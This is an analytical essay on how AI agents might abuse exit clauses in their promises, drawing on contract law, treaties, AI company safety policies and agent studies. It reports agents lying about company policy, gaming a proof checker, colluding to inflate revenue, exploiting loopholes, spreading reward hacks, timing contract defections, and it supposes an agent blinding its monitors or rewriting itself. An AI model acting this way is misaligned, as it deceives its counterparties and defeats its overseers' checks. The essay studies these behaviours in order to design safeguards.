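The wording of an exit probably strongly affects what an agent learns from it. If the clause covers only fires, floods and official orders, and lists the risks A still bears, A gets little practice at making excuses. If the clause frees A whenever "performance becomes unreasonable", A can argue every night that it should be released. If A can leave for any reason by paying a fee, it doesn't need an excuse.

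## Can an agent exploit its own exit clause?

The event clause reduced rewriting in a model where A always tells the truth about its costs. But an agent willing to delete a promise may also be willing to lie to get out of it, and lying may be easier.

### Inventing the event

As before, the work is worth 70 to B and may cost A anything from 0 to 100, the event clause releases A without charge if the cost exceeds 80, and rewriting itself costs A 60. Now suppose A can falsely claim that the cost has passed 80, for an expected penalty of only 30.

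A does the work if it costs 30 or less, which happens 30% of the time. If the cost is between 30 and 80, A falsely claims that the clause releases it. Above 80, the clause does release it. A never rewrites itself, because lying costs half as much as rewriting.

A's expected cost = 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 19.5

B's expected value = 0.3 × 70 = 21

B got 42 both when A's claims were true and under the rigid promise. So although the clause has eliminated rewriting, it has halved what B receives. Even if B received all the penalties as compensation, it would get only 36. A might accept a lower price at the start, since the clause saves it money, but A and B together gain just 1.5, compared with 12 when A's claims are true.

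| Cost to A of a false claim | A performs | A lies | A rewrites itself | Clause truly frees A | B's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 65% | 0% | 20% | 10.5 |
| 30 | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% | 21 |
| 45 | 45% | 35% | 0% | 20% | 31.5 |
| More than 60 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 42 |

A works only when it would lose less by working than by making a false claim or rewriting itself, so B's expected value is 0.7 times the smaller of A's losses from lying and rewriting. B gets at least as much work as under the rigid promise only if A would lose at least as much by lying as by rewriting itself. Increasing the loss from lying beyond that point doesn't help B, because A would rewrite itself instead.

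A large fine may not be enough to deter A from lying. If C, the arbiter, catches 60% of lies and fines A 100 each time, but A can avoid the fine by rewriting itself for 60, then a lie costs A an average of 0.6 × 60 = 36, not the 60 it would cost if A paid the fines. Unless C catches every lie, lying costs less on average than rewriting from the start, however large the fine. A deposit solves this problem because C already has the money, so A can't avoid the fine by rewriting itself.

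With a deposit, C doesn't have to investigate every claim. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an authority can commit in advance to how often it will audit people claiming benefits or tax relief. If A has deposited 125 and an investigation always finds the truth, C can check a random half of all claims, and a lie will cost A 62.5 on average. A then makes only true claims, which arise in 20% of cases, so C investigates one promise in ten. If an investigation costs 10, C spends an average of 1 per promise.

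Some current models lie in situations like this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports tests of 18 models acting as customer-service agents. The researchers first checked that a model knew what the company owed a customer, such as a refund. They then gave it a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. On average, the models made false statements in about a quarter of cases, often by inventing a company policy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did about 53% of the time.

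The customer in these tests was another program, whose initial trust in the agent varied. It detected 72% of the lies told by the models that lied most when its trust started low, but 32% when its trust started high. The models lied about equally often in both cases. B should therefore keep checking A's claims even after A has been reliable for 60 nights.

Agents can also exploit automated checks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems while a program checked their proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent noticed that the checker blocked only four commands and used another to redefine a theorem's symbols, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs in a shared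 library, and the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after the experiment began. A could likewise fool the fire clause's monitors by blocking their connections while it kept the machines running for someone else.

A might also find another agent willing to support its story. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), models ran competing coffee companies and had to meet a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that two rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. A signed statement from the data centre's owner is therefore weak evidence if the owner's agent would gain from helping A.

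### Bringing the event about

A may also cause the event that releases it. Suppose the price of electricity triples and each night's job costs A 9. The fire clause doesn't release A because of the price rise, but it may if a public authority closes the data centre. A could report a minor safety fault in its own building and ask the authority to shut it. A would then repay B 6 a night instead of spending 9, and every monitor would correctly report the closure.

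The leading case on such self-induced frustration is the Privy Council's *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), an appeal from Canada. Maritime had hired a trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, that could fish only with a type of net that required a government licence. Maritime operated five such trawlers, but the government offered it three licences and asked which ships should have them. Maritime named three other ships and claimed that its contract to hire the *St. Cuthbert* was over.

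The trial judge agreed with Maritime, but the appeal judges and then the Privy Council did not. Maritime could have had a licence for the *St. Cuthbert* if it had asked for one. Maritime had therefore stopped the ship from fishing by its own choice, and its reasons for preferring the other trawlers didn't matter. The Privy Council held that frustration must not result from the "act or election" of the party relying on it. This rule is broader than the treaty rule in Article 62, which applies when a state has caused the change by breaking an obligation.

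The rule can be harsh on a party that cannot keep all its promises. In 1980 a Dutch company, Wijsmuller, agreed to carry a drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea on one of two special barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It planned to use *Super Servant Two*, but that barge sank in January 1981 while unloading another rig. Wijsmuller had already committed *Super Servant One* to other customers, so it told the rig's owner, Lauritzen, that it would use neither barge.

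Casemine's case summary, *Lauritzen A/A v. Wijsmuller BV*, explains that the sinking didn't frustrate the contract, even if nobody had been careless, because Wijsmuller could still have used *Super Servant One* and chose not to.

The contract also contained a clause that let Wijsmuller cancel after events such as wars, strikes and accidents at sea. The trial judge accepted that Wijsmuller could use it if the sinking was not Wijsmuller's fault, and Lauritzen didn't appeal on that point. In *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990), the Court of Appeal held that the clause did not cover a sinking that reasonable care would have prevented. Lord Justice Bingham thought the opposite reading would be very one-sided, because Wijsmuller could have cancelled for free after its own carelessness, while Lauritzen would have had to pay 40% of the price to cancel. Wijsmuller also could not blame its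 crew, because English law ordinarily treats a party and its "servants and agents" as one.

A written clause can therefore protect a promisor when the doctrine of frustration would not. *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a law-journal comment on the trial judge's decision, warns that a supplier that cannot supply all its customers will probably be liable to those it leaves short, unless its contracts provide for a shortage.

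Suppose a fire destroys part of A's data centre and leaves enough machines for three of its five customers. If A drops B, it makes the same kind of choice that Maritime made. The fire clause doesn't cover how A should share the remaining machines. A and B could agree that A will serve customers in the order it made its promises to them, which would stop A from dropping whoever pays least.

### Is an upgrade the agent's own fault?

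A could also make the job impossible by changing itself. It might install an update that can't read B's data, or retrain for other work and lose the skills the job requires. It could then truthfully tell B that it can no longer do the job.

If A chose the update, A would be responsible under the reasoning in *Maritime*, even if the update was sensible and A did not intend to escape its promise. The fire clause likewise lists changes to A's goals, instructions and software among the risks that A keeps.

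The result should be the same if the operator replaces A. In law, the operator is probably the party to the contract, and it chose to replace A. B cannot tell whether A asked to be replaced, so an exception for operators would be easy to abuse.

The answer is less clear if A runs on an outside company's model and the company withdraws it. Neither A nor its operator chose this, but A may be able to use another model, much as Wijsmuller could have used another barge. A may also have known about the risk. Maritime renewed its contract at a price 25% lower after the licensing law came into force, and the Canadian appeal judges thought it had accepted the risk of not getting a licence. A release would be most reasonable if the company withdrew the model without warning and no other model could do the job.

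A security fix is a harder case. Suppose the operator discovers that A is leaking passwords, and the only safe fix will put A out of action for a week. B's data job is not a good reason to delay the fix. But if security fixes released A from its promise without payment, operators would have a reason to call every update a security fix. It seems better to let the operator install the fix immediately and pay B for the missed nights. Treating an upgrade as A's own choice only determines who bears the cost, so the operator can still go ahead with it. If the cost might tempt a small operator to postpone urgent fixes, B could agree to charge nothing for the first two nights.

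### Stretching the wording

A could interpret the exit clause too broadly instead of inventing a disaster. It might call a burst pipe a "flood", or treat the data centre as "closed" because one room is locked.

A model can exploit its own exit clause even when it correctly identifies what the other side meant. In Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin's *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), models had to comply with a user's request, such as one for "some" gold rings, while keeping as many objects as possible. Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, although it correctly answered, when asked, that the user wanted more than one. Several other models gave away more, and all the models tested are now old.

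Training can make this behaviour more sophisticated. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real sets of regulations as they were before the authorities closed known loopholes. They rewarded a model for good results under those rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61% of the historical fixes. When the researchers added new rules to block each strategy, the model often found a version of the same trick that obeyed the new wording.

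Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the model's first loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found. Penalties for false claims are therefore of limited use, and they don't deter A from making a claim that is arguably true. Asking A to judge its own claim wouldn't help much either, since the model in the study flagged only 37% of its loopholes as exploitative. However, Liu and colleagues trained their model repeatedly on each set of rules, whereas A would probably see B's clause for the first time when it made the promise.

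A and B could add a sentence forbidding A from exploiting loopholes, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that models sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning. Precise wording would probably help more. It would also protect honest agents. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that an ambiguous policy can make an agent's reasonable reading look like a mistake.

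### Taking less care

An exit clause can make A careless even if A remains honest. Suppose that A rents its machines and can pay 1 for an alarm that reduces the chance of a fire from 10% to 2%. A fire deprives B of work worth 70 and saves A an average of 50, so together they lose 20. The alarm therefore reduces their expected joint loss by 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, which is more than its price.

If a fire releases A from its promise without payment, A is better off after a fire and has no reason to buy the alarm. If A must refund 60, each fire costs it 10, but the alarm saves it only 0.8 on average, which is less than the alarm's price. A will buy the alarm only if it has to pay B more than 62.5 after a fire. A rule about fault may not help, because C might not consider A negligent for going without an extra alarm.

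### Threatening to leave

A may prefer to use the clause as a threat. Suppose a false claim costs A 30, as before, and A hints that it may have to report a fire unless B pays more. B can't tell what the work will cost A. If B offers an extra payment x on completion, A will do the work at any cost up to 30 + x, so B's expected value is

(70 − x) × (30 + x) / 100.

B does best when x is 20, which gives it 25 instead of 21. B therefore has a reason to pay 20 more for work it has already bought. A collects the 20 even when it would have done the work anyway.

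*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may misreport its needs in a negotiation, or build up trust and then defect when the stakes are highest, which it calls "last-mile betrayal". There is some evidence that current models time their defections this way. In Sajja and Zimmermann's *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models acting as suppliers or customers broke catering contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when acting as a customer, and typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived.

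Some of the contracts contained fallback terms, such as adding any shortfall to the next delivery. These terms didn't reduce the number of breaches. But nobody enforced the contracts. In the terms of the model, escape carried almost no penalty, so an agent had little reason to use a fallback instead of breaking the contract. Telling the agents not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would deal with each other again, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

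### What the safeguards cost

The table matches each abuse with a safeguard and its main drawback.

| Abuse | Safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fire | Independent verification, with the burden of proof on A | Investigations cost money, and an honest agent may lack evidence |
| Causing the closure | A fault bar that covers A's choices as well as its carelessness | C may need weeks to establish the cause |
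| Stretching the wording | A short list of defined events, with doubtful cases decided against A | A gets no release for a disaster that nobody listed |
| Taking less care | A partial payment whenever A uses the clause | A bears part of every loss, so it charges more |
| Threatening to leave | Prompt notice, and a duty to keep working until C decides | A may spend money on work it didn't owe |
| Disabling itself | A rule that upgrades and replacements are A's own choice | The operator pays even for updates it can't safely postpone |
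| Repeating any of these | A limit on the number of nights the clause can cover | A real closure may last longer |

Requiring A to prove its claim costs B little, but it can bring back the problem the clause was meant to solve. For example, a fire may destroy the records A needs as proof. If C then refuses to release A, A faces work that costs more than 80 and can rewrite itself for 60. If C wrongly refused one true claim in ten, A would rewrite itself in another 2% of cases.

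A partial payment works better in the model. Suppose A has to pay B 25 whenever it uses the clause, whether or not its claim is true. With the expected penalty of 30, a false claim now costs A 55. A does the work 55% of the time, lies 25% of the time and never rewrites itself.

B's expected value = 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 25 = 49.75

This is more than the 42 that B got when A's claims were always true, even though A still lies in a quarter of cases. B gets the most work only if a false claim costs A as much as rewriting, but B may prefer a little less work from an agent that pays when it leaves. A's expected cost rises from 19.5 to about 33.9, so A would ask for a higher price.

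Limiting how often A can use the clause protects B even when C can't detect a lie. With a limit of three nights, a dishonest A can miss only three of the last ten under the clause. But if a real fire closed the data centre for all ten, A would have to rent machines or pay damages for the other seven.

### When other agents see a false claim succeed

A's false claim could also influence other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass every test. The rules prohibited writing code to fit the tests and required an agent that could not complete the task as specified to write "ABORT" and explain why.

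All the agents had an honest exit available, and only 7% of those working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well before a cheat had been accepted but much less well afterwards. With a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

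The habit partly carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

These results don't transfer directly to exit clauses. Vaid's agents cheated to make their work look successful, whereas A would cheat to avoid work. Vaid's agents gained nothing by writing "ABORT", while a true claim under the fire clause ends A's duty for the night, so A has more reason to use its exit honestly. All the tasks were programming problems, most of the experiments used one model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

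Still, A's promise to B may be one of thousands that use the same clause and the same arbiter. If C releases A because of a false report and other agents can read the decision, they may learn that the trick works and how to do it. C should therefore investigate before it accepts a claim, at least when the decision will be public, even though this makes honest agents wait. It could also keep the details of rejected claims out of the shared record, but Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

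## What happened where governments and AI companies wrote exits into their commitments?

Governments were writing exits into their agreements long before AI agents existed. Trade agreements are the best first example because governments regularly use the exits in them.

### Safeguards in trade agreements

In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and promised to limit their taxes on imports. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over these rules in 1995. GATT's Article XIX contains a release condition called a safeguard. If a surge in imports seriously injures a domestic industry, or threatens to, the government may restrict those imports for a time.

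Under the original rules, a government that used the safeguard had to compensate the exporting countries, for example by lowering a tariff on something else, or accept equivalent retaliation. The safeguard therefore combined an event clause with something like an exit fee.

Many governments found easier exits. One was the "voluntary" export restraint, in which the importing country pressed an exporting country to limit its sales. In 1981, for example, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States. Exporters often preferred this to a tariff because scarcity let them charge higher prices. Another was the anti-dumping duty, which a government may impose if foreign companies harm its industry by selling goods below their fair value. The government owes no compensation because it is accusing those companies of unfair trade.

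Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, report that governments invoked Article XIX only 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but had used the anti-dumping clause over 2,000 times since 1970. Some of the anti-dumping complaints were presumably about real dumping, so the difference overstates how often governments swapped one exit for the other. But it suggests that governments make little use of an honest exit when a less honest one is less burdensome.

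The 1994 Agreement on Safeguards was meant to bring governments back to the official exit, safeguards. It banned new voluntary export restraints and, according to Occidental College's summary, required existing ones to end by the start of 1999. At most one exception could run for an extra year, and this was claimed only for vehicle trade between Europe and Japan. The agreement also made safeguards easier to use, by generally ruling out retaliation for the first three years, and limited how long they could last. Governments still used anti-dumping duties far more often, because those were easier to use than safeguards even after the change.

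The time limits on safeguards reduce what a government can gain by exaggerating the political pressure it faces, just as a limit on nights would reduce what A could gain by exaggerating its costs. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, analyse safeguards on the assumption that each government has private information about this pressure, much as only A knows its costs.

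A safeguard clause can keep a country in an agreement even if the country misuses the clause. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs on steel that were planned to last three years. It lifted them in December 2003, after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union threatened to retaliate. The United States remained bound by its other trade promises throughout the dispute.

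### Why an exit should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner use a model to explain why a trade agreement might need an exit that is possible but costly. Each year, two governments choose whether to keep their trade barriers low. Both do better with low barriers than with high ones, but each does best by raising its own while the other's stay low. Pressure from domestic firms makes this temptation stronger in some years than in others, and neither government can predict which years.

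Suppose first that there is no exit, and that any breach ends cooperation for good. Let T be the greatest possible temptation, G the average gain from a year of cooperation rather than a trade war, and δ the value a government puts on next year relative to this year. Cooperation is certain to last only if

δ > T / (G + T).

If T is 100 and G is 25, δ must be more than 0.8. If a government values next year at only two-thirds of this year, all future cooperation is worth 25 × (2/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 50 to it, and it will eventually break the agreement when the temptation first exceeds 50.

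With an exit added, a government can raise its barriers for one year if it publicly accepts a penalty. The other government doesn't retaliate, because it may need the same exit later. If future cooperation is still worth about 50, the first government behaves as follows.

| Temptation this year | Penalty for using the exit | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | Keeps its barriers low |
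| 70 | 40 | Accepts the penalty and returns next year |
| 70 | 60 | Breaks the agreement for good |

A penalty of 60 has no more effect than an exit fee that costs A more than rewriting itself. A very small penalty keeps both governments in the agreement, but they use the exit so often that they rarely cooperate. Rosendorff and Milner show that the governments would choose a penalty between these extremes, and that some agreement with an exit is at least as good for both as one without an exit.

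In this model, a government accepts the penalty voluntarily to preserve future cooperation, so the trade institution only has to tell the other government whether it has done so. A has no such incentive if it doesn't expect to deal with B again.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that exits make agreements easier to sign, and cite scholars who think many countries would have refused to join GATT without an exit. The US Trade Representative's *Safeguard Actions* similarly describes safeguards as giving countries flexibility they would otherwise lack to open their markets. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what countries would have signed in 1947 without the exit.

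### How common are exits from treaties?

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of more than 200 international agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). Most let a party withdraw, and states tended to choose more flexible terms when they were less certain about the future.

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. States had joined such agreements far more often than they left them, so a written exit clearly doesn't prompt most parties to leave. But the count omits states that stayed in a treaty and quietly ignored it.

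Koremenos's finding also makes it hard to measure the effect of exits. If states write exits mainly into agreements they expect to come under strain, those agreements may fail more often than others even if the exits help. The same problem would arise if A and B added a release condition only to their riskiest promises.

Rosendorff and Milner point out that arms-control treaties, unlike trade agreements, seldom let a country suspend its promises temporarily. Some do let it withdraw entirely after giving notice.

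### Leaving the nuclear and landmine treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the landmine treaty of 1997 both contain exits of this kind. Most parties to the 1968 treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and parties to the 1997 treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines.

| Term | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Landmine treaty |
|---|---|---|
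| Reason for leaving | "Extraordinary events" have jeopardised the country's supreme interests | Any, with a full explanation |
| Who judges the reason | The departing state | The departing state |
| Notice | Three months | Six months |
| Special rule for wartime | None | A state at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends |

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear sites. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other states disputed this, and the treaty's members have never formally agreed on whether North Korea left. The country tested a nuclear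 weapon in 2006.

North Korea's exit looks like the abuse described in the data-job example. It cited threats from the United States, but it was already suspected of breaking its promise, and it decided for itself whether those threats justified leaving. A clause with a notice period should specify what happens if the promisor suspends its notice. Otherwise the promisor could give notice once, suspend it on the last day, and be able to leave on one day's notice for years afterward.

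Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland used the landmine treaty's exit much more openly. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines widely in Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they formally gave notice between June and August 2025 and cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

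Each of the five had belonged to the treaty for more than ten years, so an easy exit didn't make their promises worthless from the start. The other parties also got six months' warning. But the treaty bound these countries only until they thought they might need mines, which is when the promise would have mattered most. Norway also borders Russia and could have left under the same clause, but it stayed, so the clause alone can't explain who left.

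### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. A member of its parliament acknowledged this at a briefing reported by Media Center Ukraine (2025), but argued that the country had to remove the restrictions. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty.

In a one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention without naming an article and dated the suspension from 17 July, the day before it sent the notice.

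Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, explain the decision in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukraine's government invoked Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances. It argued that Russia's use of mines gave the aggressor an unequal advantage, that Russia's leaders intended to destroy Ukraine, and that the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States pledged in 1994 not to use force against Ukraine, had failed. The government chose suspension over withdrawal because it meant to obey the treaty again once the threat had passed.

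Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and that Ukraine could have foreseen fighting some kind of war. Duncan Hollis, a law professor, had made a similar point in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). The negotiators clearly foresaw that war would tempt states to leave, and they wrote a rule to stop it. This is the strongest objection because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties didn't foresee.

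Human Rights Watch also argued, less convincingly, that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents states from using Article 62 when war breaks out. Under Article 73, the Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which seems to leave Ukraine's question open.

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law, is more sympathetic to Ukraine in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He notes that Article 62 excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, not every change they could have foreseen. Ukraine might argue that it never expected an attack by a state that could use mines when Ukraine could not. Kolb considers this argument possible but very uncertain. Even if it succeeded, he says, Ukraine could not suspend the treaty immediately on its own, because it first had to follow a procedure involving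 the other parties.

Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names six countries that formally objected: Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia. In December 2025 the members concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine didn't attend the meeting. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had already pointed out that such a meeting has no power to judge violations, and that no court seemed available to do so.

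Ukraine therefore stopped keeping its promise when the pressure became great enough, even though the exit was closed. But it hadn't abandoned the promise during an earlier, smaller war. By the two lawyers' figures, Ukraine reduced its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while it was fighting Russian-backed forces. They also say it asked in 2016 and 2018 for help with the problem of attack by a non-member, and got no response. If A and B close an exit for emergencies, A should at least have a way to ask for different terms before it resorts to ignoring the promise.

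The treaty's drafters still had a reason to close the exit. They wanted to protect people who aren't parties to the treaty and can't release anyone from it. Civilians made up 90% of recorded casualties in 2024, according to Norwegian People's Aid. These civilians are in the same position as the hospital patient whose oxygen level A promised to watch.

One state's exit can also encourage others. Ukraine cited the five withdrawals as a precedent, although those countries were at peace. Zavorotko and Plotnikov call the withdrawals "arguably the last straw". Human Rights Watch feared that other states would then copy Ukraine.

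### AI companies' safety policies

The leading AI companies have published policies on what safeguards they will have in place before they build or release more dangerous models. These are promises to the public at large, so a company doesn't need any particular promisee's consent to change them.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exit to its policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised that it would first:

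- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Like the fire clause, OpenAI's exit clause describes an event and requires notice, but it doesn't name an outside arbiter. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects safety recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions. OpenAI would therefore judge its rival's safeguards and decide whether they excuse it from its own commitment.

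Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. If every company had a similar exit, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's last condition should limit the fall, but perhaps not by much if each company only had to be slightly safer than the worst.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

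Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

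This resembles a plea of frustrated purpose. Anthropic could still keep its promise to pause, but there would be little point if pausing alone wouldn't make anyone safer. Two things weaken the plea. Competition was an obvious risk in 2023, and a promise to pause is valuable mainly because a company will be tempted to break it when rivals are catching up. Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from being released from the promise.

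Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic's promise, like OpenAI's, had an exit, so the lack of one doesn't explain why Anthropic had to rewrite it. In a footnote to the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

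Anthropic changed the policy rather than relying on this footnote. One likely reason is that the footnote covered a specific event, whereas Anthropic's complaint was about competition and regulation in general. Another is that rewriting the policy was easy, since Anthropic needed nobody else's permission and paid no fee, although its reputation suffered somewhat. The stated exit made little difference, as it would for an agent that can rewrite itself with almost no effort or penalty.

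These two companies are weak evidence about exits in general. Each chose its own wording, and OpenAI's clause matters only if a rival makes the kind of release it describes. Companies also change their promises in public. Anthropic lists its past policies on its website, including three more versions that took effect between April and May 2026, and marks the changes in each. Critics could see within hours what it had removed, whereas B may have no such record of A's instructions.

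## What do current AI agents do when a promise is cancelled or becomes impossible?

Language-model agents make more basic mistakes than governments and companies, which usually know when they are leaving a commitment. An agent may carry out a promise after the promisee has cancelled it, or drop one because a bystander told it to.

Wei and colleagues measured both mistakes with 1,440 scripted episodes in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks an AI assistant to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone later tries to cancel the booking. After some unrelated chat, the assistant sees a message that the agenda is final and has to decide whether to book the room. It has tools to book the room, check its availability and message Alice. The episodes differ in who tries to cancel, what they say, how long the assistant has to wait, and whether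 its instructions explain who may cancel a request.

Wei and colleagues ran six models on every episode. They used 360 episodes to tune the set-up and took their results from the other 1,080.

### Two opposite mistakes

Here only Alice and anyone she has named to decide can validly cancel the promise. A test has to count both promises wrongly dropped and promises wrongly kept, because an assistant could avoid the first mistake by ignoring every cancellation, or the second by obeying every one.

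The smaller models tended to act on promises that no longer bound them. Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had told it not to. It typically replied that it understood, then booked the room a few messages later when the agenda became final. It seems to have lost track of the cancellation rather than disagreed with it.

Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model from the same family, never did this after Alice cancelled the promise directly, and neither did GPT-6.1 Sol. But when their instructions didn't explain who may cancel, they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct request in 89% and 83% of runs respectively, mostly without asking Alice. The colleague's request did not cause all of these drops, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of the promises that nobody had tried to cancel, and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% all came from one badly designed task,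 which asked it to post an announcement without giving it the text.

Bystanders could also revive a cancelled promise. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did in 8%.

A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a request raised the share of episodes that GPT-6.1 Sol handled correctly from 50% to 81%, and Qwen3.8-27B's share from 35% to 63%. The policy didn't help the smaller Qwen3.5-9B remember Alice's cancellations. So a clause about who can release A is useful to B only if A can also remember on night 60 what B told it on night 40.

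### When a colleague says the act is impossible

Wei et al. come closest to an event clause in the episodes where a colleague tells the assistant that the room is closed on Friday. Four of the models used the checking tool in at most 35% of these runs, while Qwen3.8-27B used it in 56% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65%.

To respond correctly, the assistant must first check the claim. If the claim is true, the assistant should drop the promise and tell Alice why. If it is false, the assistant should book the room. The table shows how often each model got everything right.

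| Model | True claim, no policy | True claim, with policy | False claim, no policy | False claim, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 3% | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 14% | 36% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 17% | 22% | 19% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 6% | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 11% | 17% | 53% |

The figures for true claims are low because most models either dropped the promise without checking or didn't tell Alice. An honest agent with a valid excuse could therefore still leave B waiting for output that will never arrive. The policy unsurprisingly made little difference in most cases, since it covers people who try to cancel a request but not people who say it is impossible.

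The figures for false claims probably understate how well the larger models perform. GPT-6.1 Sol often found that the room was open, confirmed that Alice still wanted it, and then asked the colleague about the discrepancy. A real colleague would probably have answered, but the simulation never sent a reply, so the model kept waiting and didn't book the room. In half of its runs with a false claim and no policy, it checked the claim and still failed to act. But if A waits all night for an answer about a rumoured fire, B gets no output, which is a good reason for the fire clause to keep A working until C, the arbiter, decides.

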